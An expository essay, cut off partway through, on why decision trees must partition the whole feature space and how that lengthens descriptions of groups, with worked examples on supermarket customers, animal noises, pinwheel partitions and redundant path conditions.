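# Why decision trees must partition the whole feature space, and what that adds to the description of a group

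## Decision trees, groups and how conditions are counted

A decision tree sorts cases into classes through a series of questions, each usually about one feature. The classical algorithms ID3, C4.5 and CART build a tree from data, from the top down. At each step they choose the question that best separates the classes, split the data by the answer, and repeat the process on each part. A person can follow a case through the finished tree by hand, as with a flow chart.

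Decision trees are considered interpretable because the questions that lead to a prediction also explain it. Most of the field has taken this idea for granted for at least two decades, according to *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). Analysts also use trees to describe groups that were formed in other ways. For example, someone who has clustered a customer database can train a tree to predict the cluster labels and then read a description of each cluster off the tree.

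But a tree, unlike a description of a group, must assign every possible input to a group, including combinations of feature values that nobody has ever observed. Some of the conditions on the path to a group are there only for that purpose. Lawless and Günlük (2022), in *Cluster Explanation via Polyhedral Descriptions*, compared trees with descriptions that don't have to cover the whole space and concluded that a full division of the space "may lead to more complicated descriptions". How much more complicated depends on what one counts and what the description is for.

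### A small tree

In this example, each of eight supermarket customers has two features, visits per month and average spend per visit. The customers are already sorted into three groups.

| Group | Customers (visits per month, spend per visit) |
|---|---|
| Occasional | (1, $20), (2, $10), (2, $30) |
| Weekly | (4, $80), (5, $90) |
| Daily | (12, $10), (15, $20), (20, $15) |

This tree reproduces the groups without error:

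```
Spend under $50?
├─ no:  weekly
└─ yes: fewer than 8 visits?
        ├─ yes: occasional
        └─ no:  daily
```

Each question is a test. The first test is the root, and the end points, which carry the names of the groups, are the leaves. A path is the sequence of tests and answers from the root to one leaf. Each answer on the path supplies a condition, which is one constraint such as "spend under $50", and joining the conditions with "and" gives a description. For example, if a customer spends under $50 per visit and comes at least 8 times a month, the path ends at the daily leaf and the customer belongs to the daily group. *Shallow decision trees for explainable k-means clustering* (Laber, Murtinho and Oliveira, 2021) defines the explanation of a cluster as the logical AND of the conditions on the path to its leaf.

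The feature space is the set of all possible combinations of feature values, whether or not any customer has them. Here it is a chart with visits along the bottom and spend up the side. The root test splits the chart with a horizontal line at $50. The second test splits only the area below that line, with a vertical line at 8 visits. The resulting three rectangles, one per leaf, fill the chart.

### Classifying new cases and describing finished groups

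The supermarket might use this tree to sort next month's new customers. This is classification. The model must be able to assign any possible customer to a group, and it succeeds if it correctly assigns a high share of customers who were not in the original data. Alternatively, the groups may be final, and a manager may want to know what the daily customers have in common. This is cluster description, which doesn't require assigning hypothetical customers to a group.

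For Lawless and Günlük, the aim of classification is to maximise accuracy, while the aim of cluster description is to find the simplest explanation that is accurate enough. The explanations don't have to partition the feature space, so a new data point can fall outside all of them. They define "accurate enough" as a cap on the number of data points that the descriptions may get wrong. In their experiments, they first looked for the lowest number of errors they could reach, and then for the simplest descriptions with at most 5 percent more errors than that. In practice, then, accuracy still came first, and simplicity decided among descriptions that were almost equally accurate.

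Some trees are used both to explain groups and to assign new points to them. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) define the clusters with a tree that has one leaf per cluster, which makes the clustering somewhat worse. The path to a leaf then explains why a point is in its cluster. The same tree can assign points that arrive later, which they count among its benefits. Someone who wants both has much more reason to accept the demands of full coverage than the manager does, whose groups are already finished.

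### A description that only has to fit the members

A member-only description is a set of conditions that hold for a group's members and exclude the known non-members. It has no duty to cover the rest of the space, or to avoid overlap with other descriptions where there is no data. For the supermarket, one condition per group is enough:

- occasional: fewer than 3 visits
- weekly: $50 or more per visit
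- daily: at least 8 visits

All eight customers satisfy the description of their own group and no other. The new description of the daily group is the old path without "spend under $50". That condition could exclude only frequent visitors who spend a lot, and the table has none. For the occasional group, deleting "spend under $50" leaves "fewer than 8 visits", which also includes both weekly customers. The short description is possible only because the threshold can move from 8 to 3. So some of the savings come from deleting conditions and some from choosing new ones. A test on a path is redundant if the remaining tests guarantee the same prediction without it. This tree has no redundant tests, so neither kind of saving comes from removing one.

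Both sets of descriptions fit the data, but they can classify new customers differently. The tree's rule for the occasional group covers every point in its rectangle, including a newcomer with 6 visits at $20. No customer in the table comes between 6 and 11 times a month, so the data are not enough to tell whether "occasional" is right for this newcomer, who fits none of the three member-only descriptions. Another newcomer, with 12 visits at $90, falls in the tree's weekly leaf but fits two of the member-only descriptions, weekly and daily.

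Under the definition that Lawless and Günlük use, a data point is correctly explained if it lies inside the description of its own cluster and outside the descriptions of all the others. Points outside the dataset are not counted, so neither newcomer matters. Rule learning has long used the same standard. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) worked with "covers", which are descriptions that fit all the positive examples of a concept and none of the negative ones.

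Researchers disagree about how much a description should exclude. Downey and Ravi (2025), in *Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information*, explain finished clusters with tags, and accept a set of tags as valid when every item in the cluster has at least one of them. This definition ignores items outside the cluster, so a tag shared by the whole dataset would be a valid description of every cluster. Requiring descriptions to exclude known non-members rules this out. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Interpretable Clustering*, call for explanations that do not overlap between clusters at all, and say that trees achieve this through their splits. Descriptions that match only a cluster's members meet this demand on the data, but not in the rest of the feature space.

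Dropping the requirement to cover the whole feature space does not by itself make descriptions short. Hu and colleagues describe one dataset, with two features and three clusters, in several ways. Their tree uses five conditions, their flat rules use six, and their boxes around the clusters use twelve, though neither the rules nor the boxes have to fill the plane. The example is meant to illustrate the forms, and its rules and boxes are not the shortest possible. The supermarket descriptions are short because they came from a search for the fewest conditions that work. Not having to cover the whole space only gave that search more descriptions to choose from.

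### Ways of counting

A second tree for the same customers, which tests only the number of visits, helps to distinguish the counts. The root test, "fewer than 3 visits?", picks out the occasional group, and a second test, "fewer than 8 visits?", separates the weekly group from the daily group.

The most direct count is the number of tests on a path, also known as the depth of the leaf. In the first tree it is 1 for the weekly group and 2 for the other two. Laber and colleagues average this over the data, so that large groups weigh more:

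average depth = (sum over groups of group size × depth of its leaf) / number of points

The average is (2×1 + 3×2 + 3×2)/8 = 1.75 for the first tree and (3×1 + 2×2 + 3×2)/8 = 1.625 for the second. They also propose a variant that skips any condition already implied by another on the same path. The daily path in the second tree has the conditions "at least 3 visits" and "at least 8 visits". Skipping the first lowers that tree's average to 1.25.

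Some evidence suggests that depth affects how easily people understand a tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question had more influence than the number of leaves or the number of branches per node. Deeper questions took longer and felt harder, and these differences were statistically significant in almost all comparisons. The fall in correct answers on most tasks was not significant. Negated statements had a larger effect than extra depth, so the number of conditions is only a rough proxy for effort.

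Another measure is explanation size, which *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) defines as the number of different features on the path to a leaf. The weekly path in the second tree, "at least 3 and fewer than 8 visits", has two tests but an explanation size of 1, which seems fair, since most people would read it as a single range. The paper gives an example from a dataset called Sensorless, in which two trees of equal size each have a leaf that covers about 11,500 examples of the same class. In the CART tree, the rule for that leaf gives a range for one feature and a limit on each of two others. In the paper's tree, the rule is a range for one feature. The explanation sizes are 3 and 1, whereas counting each end of a range as a condition gives 4 and 2. The measure is still in use. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*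 (2026) cites it, with the caveat that a complete path need not be a minimal explanation.

Both supermarket trees have one leaf per group, but a group can have several. *ExKMC* (2020) deliberately builds trees with more leaves than clusters, and describing a group with several leaves means joining their paths with "or". The number of leaves is therefore also the number of separate rules one can read off a tree, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out.

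To compare whole sets of descriptions, one can add up the conditions over all groups. Each supermarket tree has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 conditions, and the member-only set has 3. The complexity score of Lawless and Günlük refines this sum. It applies to half-spaces, each of which is everything on one side of a straight cut. A cut may involve one feature, as in "visits at least 8", or combine several, as in "2 × visits + spend at most 60". Each half-space adds the number of features it uses plus one to the score, which is totaled over all groups. A one-feature test therefore adds 2, and a cut that combines two features adds 3, less than the 4 added by two one-feature tests. For trees and descriptions with one feature per condition, the score is twice the number of conditions, which gives 10 for each supermarket tree and 6 for the member-only set.

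No tree could lower the supermarket's score of 10, because three groups need at least three leaves, and a tree of yes-or-no tests with three leaves always has paths of length 1, 2 and 2. With more groups, the score also depends on the tree's shape. With four leaves, a balanced tree has 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 conditions and scores 16, while a chain has 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 and scores 18. The scores that Lawless and Günlük report for trees on real data fit this arithmetic. Adult, a dataset of 32,561 records in three clusters, also scores 10. A zoo dataset with four clusters scores 18, as a chain would, and the Framingham dataset, with eight clusters, scores 48, as a tree with eight paths of three tests each would.

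| Count | First tree | Visits-only tree | Member-only | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the longest description | 2 | 2 | 1 | How long can the explanation for one customer get? |
| Average conditions per customer | 1.75 | 1.625 | 1 | How long is it on average? |
| Most distinct features in one description | 2 | 1 | 1 | How many facts about a customer must one look up? |
| Leaves per group | 1 | 1 | none | Does a group have one rule or several alternatives? |
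| Total conditions over all groups | 5 | 5 | 3 | How long are the separate descriptions together? |
| Complexity score | 10 | 10 | 6 | The same, where cuts may combine features |
| Distinct features over all groups | 2 | 1 | 2 | How many kinds of data must one collect? |
| Conditions or tests, each written once | 2 | 2 | 3 | How large is the whole model on the page? |

The member-only set is not best in every row, since the visits-only tree uses fewer distinct features over all groups. A member-only set could match the tree by describing the weekly group as "at least 3 and fewer than 8 visits", but its score would rise from 6 to 8. Using fewer features can therefore increase complexity, and for much the same reason Lawless and Günlük treat low complexity and few features as two versions of the problem, to be solved separately.

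The last row is the more serious objection. Each tree as drawn has two tests, fewer than the three conditions of the member-only set. The total is 5 because the root test is counted again for every group beneath it. Lawless and Günlük count this way deliberately, to make trees comparable with descriptions that share nothing. That is reasonable when each group's description has to stand alone, as in a memo about the daily customers, but it counts too heavily against the tree when the reader can see the whole diagram. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) separates the two situations, using the tree's depth to bound the explanation of one case and the number of nodes to bound the explanation of the entire model. The claim that full coverage lengthens descriptions applies to groups taken one at a time.

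## Why a tree must assign every possible point

A tree trained with a different algorithm might have put the supermarket's newcomer, with 6 visits at $20, into another group, but it would still have put the newcomer into some group. A short proof shows that the leaves of a tree fill the whole feature space, whatever tests the tree contains.

### The leaves always form a partition

A decision tree with no tests has a single leaf whose region is the whole feature space, so its leaves form a partition, with no gaps or overlaps. Every other tree can be built from this one by repeatedly replacing a leaf with a test that leads to two new leaves. Each point in the old leaf's region gets exactly one answer to the test, yes or no, so the two new regions fill the old one without overlapping. The other regions don't change, so the leaves still form a partition. By induction, the leaves of every tree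 partition the feature space.

The data influence where the cuts fall, but not whether the regions fill the space. The kind of test doesn't matter either, as long as every point gets exactly one answer. A gap can appear only if some points have no answer, such as when a tree branches on country and has no branch for a country missing from the data.

The proof also shows that the regions are made by cutting. *Efficient Subgroup Analysis via Optimal Trees with Global Parameter Fusion* (2026) describes a one-to-one correspondence between trees and "hierarchical" partitions, which are made by splitting a box along one coordinate and then splitting the parts in the same way. This is right if the order of the cuts counts as part of the partition. Otherwise, two trees can share one partition. For example, a square is divided into the same four quarters whether the vertical or the horizontal cut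 comes first.

### Three separate demands

The leaves of a tree therefore meet three demands:

- No gaps: every possible point lies in some region.
- No overlaps: no possible point lies in two regions.
- Successive cuts: one can produce the regions by cutting the space in two, then cutting each part in two, and so on.

A set of descriptions can cover every possible point and still overlap, or avoid overlap and leave gaps. Descriptions that cover every point without overlapping form a partition, even if they weren't made by successive cuts. Member-only descriptions don't have to cover every point, avoid overlap or come from successive cuts.

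Gao and Ester draw a similar distinction in *Turning Clusters into Patterns*. They describe a decision tree as solving a partitioning problem with an extra constraint, that it must partition the space as well as the data, while cluster description is a covering problem in which rectangles may overlap. Every partition is also a cover, so partitioning methods usually work for cluster description too, but they typically produce more rectangles than necessary.

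Forbidding overlaps makes the groups depend on one another. A description of the daily customers must then avoid the regions that the other descriptions cover, even where those regions contain no data, whereas otherwise only the data would determine whether it is right. Lawless and Günlük decided against this restriction, partly because it would make their optimisation problem much harder and partly because it may be too strict where an overlap is unlikely to contain data. Many of the descriptions in their experiments did overlap, but the overlaps contained few data points.

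Gao and Ester call partitioning "easier" than covering because there are fewer partitions to search through. That seems to contradict Lawless and Günlük, but trees have the further advantage of being built by successive cuts. After a cut, the best way to divide one side doesn't depend on how the other is divided. Chatterjee and Goswami (2019), in *Adaptive Estimation of Multivariate Piecewise Polynomials and Bounded Variation Functions*, use this independence for data on a regular grid. A grid contains a manageable number of rectangles, so a program can find the best tree for the small ones first and combine the results, in time polynomial in the number of data points. No such shortcut is apparent for arbitrary divisions into rectangles in two or more dimensions, and there are far too many to try one by one. So there is a practical reason to require successive cuts even when they don't help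 the reader of a description.

### The price in path length

Suppose each group has one leaf, and give a leaf at depth d the weight 2^(−d), which is 1/2 at depth 1, 1/4 at depth 2 and so on. In any tree of yes-or-no tests with K leaves at depths d₁ to d_K, the weights add up to exactly 1:

2^(−d₁) + 2^(−d₂) + … + 2^(−d_K) = 1

The same induction proves this. A tree with no tests has one leaf at depth 0, with weight 1. Replacing a leaf at depth d with a test splits its weight of 2^(−d) into two equal halves, so the sum stays the same. The formula is the equality case of Kraft's inequality in coding theory, which limits how short codewords can be if none may be the beginning of another.

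A short path for one group therefore forces longer paths for others. With ten groups, the smallest possible total path length is 34 tests, with six paths of length 3 and four of length 4. If one group's path is a single test, it uses half of the available weight. The other nine groups must share the other half, and their paths total at least 38 tests, or 4.2 on average.

The formula also gives a lower bound on the total. Because 2^(−x) is a convex function, its value at the average depth is at most the average of the weights, which is 1/K:

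2^(−average depth) ≤ 1/K, so average depth ≥ log₂ K and total depth ≥ K log₂ K

A tree reaches this bound only if all its leaves have the same depth, which requires K to be a power of two. For other values of K, *Binary entropy function*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives a rule for the exact minimum. The root adds one test to each of the K paths, and dividing the leaves as evenly as possible keeps the total lowest, so the minimum for K leaves is K plus the minimum for each half. This equals K(m + 1) − 2^m, where m is log₂ K rounded up.

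The chain, in which every test splits off a single leaf, is the other extreme. Biologists use the sum of leaf depths, called the Sackin index, to measure how unbalanced an evolutionary tree is. Fischer (2018) proved in *Extremal values of the Sackin balance index for rooted binary trees* that the sum for a tree with K leaves is at most K(K + 1)/2 − 1 and that only the chain reaches this maximum.

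| Groups (K) | K log₂ K | Smallest total depth | Total depth of a chain | One condition per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 20 | 27 | 7 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 35 | 8 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 34 | 54 | 10 |

The last column gives the fewest conditions possible with member-only descriptions. Kraft's equality doesn't apply to them, so one group can have a short description without lengthening any other. With two groups, member-only descriptions save nothing, because a single test already gives each group one condition. With ten groups, the smallest tree needs more than three times as many conditions as the shortest member-only set. Real trees can fall anywhere between the two extremes. For example, on a dataset with ten clusters, the CART tree in Lawless and Günlük's experiments has a complexity score of 82, which corresponds to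 41 tests.

A tree can lower the average depth per data point by giving the large groups the short paths. For groups that make up shares p₁ to p_K of the data, Kraft's equality implies

average depth per data point ≥ p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + … + p_K log₂(1/p_K)

For the supermarket, with groups of 3, 2 and 3 customers, the bound is 1.56 tests. The visits-only tree averages 1.625, and no other tree with three leaves has a lower average. When one group contains nearly all the data, the bound is close to zero, and the average can be close to one test.

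The bound applies to the number of tests, and merging tests of the same feature into one range can leave fewer conditions. For example, if the ten groups are age bands, the paths to them contain at least 34 tests in total. But 18 conditions are enough to describe the bands, two for each of the eight middle bands and one for each outer band. Tests of yes-or-no features can't be merged this way, because a second test of the same feature on a path would add no information.

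### Ten animals with one noise each

Yes-or-no features also make it possible to measure how much each demand lengthens a description. Lawless and Günlük use a small example with dogs and cats. "Barks" describes the dogs and "meows" describes the cats, but both descriptions fit an animal that does both. Adding "doesn't bark" to the cats' description removes the overlap. If there are also frogs, the cats' description needs "doesn't ribbit" as well, and it gets longer only to deal with animals that hardly ever occur.

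With ten animals, the example has ten yes-or-no features, one for each noise: dogs bark, cats meow, frogs ribbit, cows moo, sheep bleat, pigs oink, horses neigh, lions roar, owls hoot and ducks quack. Each known animal makes only its own noise, so only ten of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations occur in the data. The member-only descriptions have one condition each, 10 in total.

With these data, a tree that tests for one noise at a time can do no better than a chain, because each test separates only one kind of animal from the rest. "Does it bark?" separates the dogs, and "does it meow?" separates the cats. If the tests follow the order above, the dogs have a path of one test, the cats two, and so on up to the owls with nine. The ducks also have nine, since they are what remains after nine negative answers. The path lengths add up to 1 + 2 + … + 9 + 9 = 54, which is the maximum that Fischer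 proved for ten leaves.

On this tree, the weight 2^(−d) is the share of the feature space that a leaf covers. The dog leaf covers 512 of the 1,024 combinations, the cat leaf 256, the frog leaf 128, and the owl and duck leaves two each. The tree classifies an animal that barks and meows as a dog because the barking test comes first. If the first two tests were swapped, it would classify the animal as a cat. An animal that makes no noise, such as a silent rabbit, reaches the duck leaf, whose path does not include a test for quacking.

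Each of the ten member-only descriptions covers 512 combinations. Their total is five times the size of the feature space, so they must overlap a great deal. The animal that barks and meows fits the descriptions of both a dog and a cat, and the silent rabbit fits none of the ten.

To find out which demand makes the tree so long, one can add them to the member-only descriptions separately.

If the only requirement is that the descriptions leave no gaps, at least one must include the silent animal. That description can't require any noise, so it has to exclude the nine other known animals by forbidding their noises, which takes nine conditions. The other nine descriptions still need only one condition each, for a total of 18.

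If the descriptions only have to avoid overlapping, the minimum is 54 conditions. Any two descriptions, such as those of the cats and the frogs, must each fit their own animal, so neither can require any of the other eight noises, and the two can't conflict there. They avoid overlapping only if one requires its own animal's noise and the other forbids that noise. Each such prohibition separates just one pair, and ten animals form 45 pairs, so the descriptions need at least 45 prohibitions. If every description also requires its own animal's noise, the total is 45 + 10 = 55. At most one description can drop that requirement, because two without it would overlap, and dropping it once brings the total to 54.

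| What the ten descriptions must do | Fewest conditions | Barks and meows | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the known animals | 10 | dog and cat | no group |
| Also leave no gaps | 18 | dog and cat | duck |
| Also avoid overlaps, with every animal keeping its own noise | 55 | dog | no group |
| Also leave no gaps and avoid overlaps | 54 | dog | duck |
| Come from a tree with one noise per test | 54 | dog | duck |

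(The last two columns assume the order dog, cat, …, duck wherever there is a choice.)

So avoiding overlaps accounts for the whole length of the tree's descriptions. The 55-condition set has no overlaps and leaves out only the silent animal, and dropping "quacks" from the ducks' description closes that gap and removes one condition. For K animals, the total number of conditions is K for member-only descriptions, 2K − 2 for descriptions without gaps, and K(K + 1)/2 − 1 for descriptions with neither gaps nor overlaps. With 100 animals, the totals are 100, 198 and 5,049.

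This is an extreme case, but when all features are yes-or-no, descriptions that don't overlap always need a minimum number of conditions. A description with c conditions on different features covers a share 2^(−c) of the space. If descriptions don't overlap, their shares add up to at most 1, so by the argument in the previous section they need the same minimum of K log₂ K conditions in total. This holds whether or not they leave gaps or come from a tree.

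Combining features in one test could shorten the paths. The test "Does it make at least one of these five noises?" divides the animals evenly, and a tree of such tests needs only 34 tests. But each test includes several noises, so the tree has a complexity score of 118, more than the chain's 108. The best mixture of single and combined tests scores 102, and the member-only set scores 20.

### A partition that no tree can produce

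In the animal example the demand for successive cuts added nothing, because the shortest non-overlapping descriptions already had the form of a tree. Its effect is visible in a square that five rectangles fill completely, without overlapping, in the shape of a pinwheel:

```
y
3 ┌───┬───────┐
  │   │   C   │
2 │ D ├───┬───┤
  │   │ E │   │
1 ├───┴───┤ B │
  │   A   │   │
0 └───────┴───┘
  0   1   2   3  x
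```

Inside the square, two conditions are enough to describe each outer rectangle. A, for example, is "x under 2 and y under 1". The centre, E, needs four, so the five descriptions have 12 conditions in total.

No tree can produce exactly these five regions. Its first test would have to cut the whole square from one side to the other. A vertical cut to the left of x = 2 goes through A, and one at x = 2 or further right goes through C. A horizontal cut below y = 2 goes through B, and one at y = 2 or higher goes through D. Whatever the first test is, at least one rectangle ends up on both sides of it, so the tree needs at least six leaves for five regions. This tree has six:

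```
x under 1?
├─ yes: y under 1?
│       ├─ yes: A
│       └─ no:  D
└─ no:  y at least 2?
        ├─ yes: C
        └─ no:  x at least 2?
                ├─ yes: B
                └─ no:  y under 1?
                        ├─ yes: A
                        └─ no:  E
```

The first cut, at x = 1, splits A in two, so the tree needs two paths for A, one with two tests and one with four. The six paths have 17 tests in total, and no other tree for this square has fewer. Merging tests of the same feature reduces the 17 tests to 15 conditions. The three conditions beyond the original 12 all come from A, which now needs 2 + 3 conditions instead of 2.

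Mathematicians call a division of a rectangle into smaller rectangles "guillotine" if successive full cuts can produce it. *Combinatorics of rectangulations* (2024) and *Patterns in rectangulations. Part I* (2025) both state that a division is guillotine if and only if it contains no "windmill", a set of four segments arranged like the four inner walls around E. The pinwheel and its mirror image are therefore the only obstacles in two dimensions, although the rectangles in a larger pinwheel can themselves be subdivided. Chatterjee and Goswami call partitions that correspond to no decision tree "nonhierarchical", and say they know of no earlier study of such partitions in their field.

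The pinwheel causes trouble only if the data fill the rectangles so fully that every cut splits a group. If each rectangle had just one data point, at its centre, a tree could cut between the points and would need only five leaves, with a total depth of 12. Member-only descriptions of the same five points would need 6 conditions, one for each outer point and two for the centre.

### Binary space partitions

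Computer graphics researchers have studied how much successive cuts can add in larger arrangements since the 1980s. A binary space partition divides a scene with a plane, then divides each part again, until the objects in it are separated. Programs use the resulting tree to work out which surfaces hide others from a given viewpoint, and games such as *Doom* and *Quake* relied on this method. Each cut may split objects that were whole, and the program needs more memory and time as the number of fragments grows.

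Paterson and Yao (1990), in *Optimal binary space partitions for orthogonal objects*, studied objects that are parallel to the coordinate axes, as the cuts of ordinary decision trees are. For n such line segments in the plane, they found a way to choose the cuts so that no segment is cut more than twice, which leaves at most 3n fragments.

Rectangles that fill a region without gaps are closer to the leaves of a decision tree. *Exact Size of Binary Space Partitionings and Improved Rectangle Tiling Algorithms* (Berman, DasGupta and Muthukrishnan, 2002) proves that 2n − 1 leaves are always enough for n such rectangles, so in two dimensions the need for successive cuts never quite doubles the number of regions. It also proves that some arrangements need close to 3n/2 leaves. The construction reflects one pinwheel to get four, merges rectangles that meet along the joins, and shifts some of the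 walls slightly so that no single cut can deal with two pinwheels at once. This gives 13 rectangles that need at least 17 leaves. Repeating the process gives 41 rectangles that need at least 57.

A tree with few leaves can still have long paths. *Binary Space Partitions for Axis-Parallel Line Segments* considers n segments arranged like a staircase. A cut through the middle divides the steps evenly but slices many segments, while a cut near one end slices few segments but separates only a few steps from the rest. Keeping the number of fragments proportional to n therefore makes the longest path grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, and keeping every path within a multiple of log n makes the number of fragments grow at least as fast as n log n. The proof covers only axis-parallel cuts.

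In three dimensions, the number of fragments can grow faster than the number of objects. Paterson and Yao showed that n axis-parallel segments or rectangles never need more than a constant times n^(3/2) fragments, and that some arrangements need a number of that order. Their example is a grid of interlocking rods, with m² rods in each of the three directions. At each of m³ grid points, three rods, one from each direction, pass close to each other, and the first cut that separates them there must slice at least one. With m = 10, there are 300 rods and at least 1,000 slices.

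For line segments in d dimensions, the corresponding growth rate is n^(d/(d−1)), so the exponent falls from 3/2 in three dimensions to 4/3 in four and approaches 1 as d grows. This result covers only segments, which are thin in every direction but one, so it does not show that successive cuts matter little for trees with many features. Paterson and Yao left the case of higher-dimensional rectangles open.

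The rods also leave empty space between them, which the leaves of a tree can't do. Hershberger and Suri, in *Binary Space Partitions for 3D Subdivisions*, point out that filling this space takes 2m³ small cubes, so the m³ slices no longer grow faster than the number of boxes. To get a stronger lower bound for boxes that fill the space, they split each rod lengthwise into m thinner rods, which gives 3m³ thin rods and 2m³ cubes, or 5m³ boxes. Near each of the m³ grid points, some cut still has to go through a whole bundle of m thin rods, which makes at least m⁴ slices in total. For n boxes, this lower bound grows as n^(4/3).

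With m = 10, for example, 5,000 boxes partition the space, but any tree that reproduces them with axis-parallel cuts needs at least 15,000 leaves. With m = 100, the minimum ratio of leaves to boxes rises from 3 to 21. Hershberger and Suri also proved an upper bound of roughly n^1.42 leaves, so boxes that fill the space never need as many leaves as the worst arrangements of separate objects.

Chatterjee and Goswami use results of this kind to show that an optimal regression tree can still estimate well when the true regions don't form a tree partition. Splitting one region across several leaves does little harm to prediction, as long as there are enough data to estimate each leaf. But a reader who wants a description of that region has to find all of its leaves and combine them.

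## Tests on a path that the group does not need

Some of the tests on a path are there only because the learning algorithm needed them to separate other data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance-Aware Rule*, describe this as inheritance: each leaf takes over all the conditions above it, whether or not they matter for its own class. A textbook tree that *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* uses as an example predicts whether someone reads or skips a post in an online discussion:

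```
Is the post long?
├─ yes: skips
└─ no:  does it start a new thread?
        ├─ yes: reads
        └─ no:  is the author known?
                ├─ yes: reads
                └─ no:  skips
```

The path to the lower "reads" leaf gives the description "short, follow-up, known author". But the tree also predicts "reads" for every short post that starts a new thread, whoever wrote it, so "short, known author" is enough. The condition "follow-up" is on the path only because the thread test had already split off the new threads. Similarly, "short" is unnecessary in the description of the lower "skips" leaf, since the tree predicts "skips" for all long posts.

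Hong and colleagues trace these conditions to arithmetic. The share of a class before a split is a weighted average of its shares on the two sides, so a test that raises the share on one side must lower it on the other. Suppose a node contains 70 cases of class 1 and 30 of class 0. A good test might send 63 cases of class 1 and 7 of class 0 to one side, leaving 7 and 23 on the other. The tree must still put the seven remaining class 1 cases in a leaf of their own, and their path now includes a condition that made their class less likely. Hong and colleagues call such conditions "mismatched", but treat them only as possibly unneeded, because a mismatched condition can still be necessary. In the reading tree, both unneeded conditions are mismatched.

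### What makes a test redundant

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, compared paths with the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee the same prediction. Their longer paper of 2022, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, defines these sets for paths. Take a path that ends in class c. For each feature i on the path, let Sᵢ be the set of values that the path's tests allow. A subset Z of these features is sufficient if

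for every point x in the feature space: if xᵢ is in Sᵢ for all i in Z, then the tree predicts c for x.

A path explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The other features on the path are redundant. Trying to remove the features one at a time is enough to find an explanation, because adding conditions to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

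The definition of a redundant test covers every point in the feature space, including combinations of feature values that nobody has observed. Dropping a redundant test therefore leaves the tree's prediction unchanged everywhere, which is a stricter standard than a description of only the group's members has to meet.

A path can have several explanations, and a feature that is redundant in one may be necessary in another. The definition also merges all tests of one feature. In the visits-only supermarket tree, "at least 3 visits" and "at least 8 visits" become one condition, and neither counts as redundant. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) count every condition separately. They call a condition locally redundant if the rest of its path implies it, as "at least 8" implies "at least 3". They call it globally redundant if dropping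 it widens the region, but only into areas where other paths predict the same class. "Follow-up" in the reading tree is globally redundant.

A test can be globally redundant only if its group has at least two leaves. If the group has only one, widening that leaf's region always takes in points from other groups. The first supermarket tree therefore has no redundant tests. The tree for the ten animals has none either, although its descriptions are much longer than the member-only ones. Counts of redundant tests thus capture only part of what a member-only description can save, because they leave out every condition that matters only for points outside the data.

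### At least one of m features

The ten animals behave very differently if they form a single group. Suppose the task is to tell whether an animal makes at least one of the ten noises. With m yes-or-no features, the function is

f(x₁, …, xₘ) = 1 if at least one xᵢ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* proves that any tree that computes this function has a path of m tests to a point for which one condition is enough. The proof assumes that the answer to every test in the tree makes a difference.

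Whichever feature the root tests, the answer 1 settles the matter, so that branch ends in a leaf. After the answer 0, the remaining question is whether at least one of the other m − 1 features is 1. This is the same problem with one feature fewer, so the next test also has a leaf on one side and the rest of the problem on the other. The tree must therefore be a chain. If it tests the features in the order x₁ to xₘ, its longest path to the prediction 1 has the conditions

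x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, …, xₘ₋₁ = 0, xₘ = 1.

The condition xₘ = 1 by itself guarantees the prediction, so the other m − 1 conditions on the path are redundant. Testing the features in a different order changes only which feature comes last. Even the smallest correct tree has this path, so a better learning algorithm cannot remove it. The 2020 paper proves a similar result with pairs of features, where a path through all the features reduces to two conditions.

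For the ten noises, the paths to "makes a noise" have 1, 2, …, and 10 tests, or 55 in total. Ten tests would be enough, one per path. The other 45 each rule out a noise that came earlier in the chain. They were necessary when each animal was a separate group, but now they only separate members of the same group.

The longest path is also the rarest, covering one of the 1,024 possible combinations. All nine redundant paths together cover 511. Users of the tree will therefore not necessarily encounter the longest path often.

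### Five tests that reduce to two

A tree for finished games of tic-tac-toe has the same problem on a smaller scale. OSDT (Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), a program that searches for the best compromise between few errors and few leaves, produced the tree. Each of the tree's five features records whether X holds a particular square, either the centre or one of the corners. A prediction of 1 means that X has won.

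```
x1: X in the centre?
├─ yes: 1
└─ no:  x2: X top left?
        ├─ yes: x4: X bottom left?
        │       ├─ yes: 1
        │       └─ no:  x5: X top right?
        │               ├─ yes: 1
        │               └─ no:  0
        └─ no:  x3: X bottom right?
                ├─ no:  0
                └─ yes: x4: X bottom left?
                        ├─ yes: 1
                        └─ no:  x5: X top right?
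                                ├─ yes: 1
                                └─ no:  0
```

The longest path to a predicted win has the conditions x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 and x5 = 1. According to *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 are enough. To check this, one can fix these two features and try all eight combinations of the others:

| Centre (x1) | Top left (x2) | Bottom left (x4) | Last test before the leaf | Prediction |
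|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | top right: yes | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | bottom left: yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | top right: yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | bottom left: yes | 1 |
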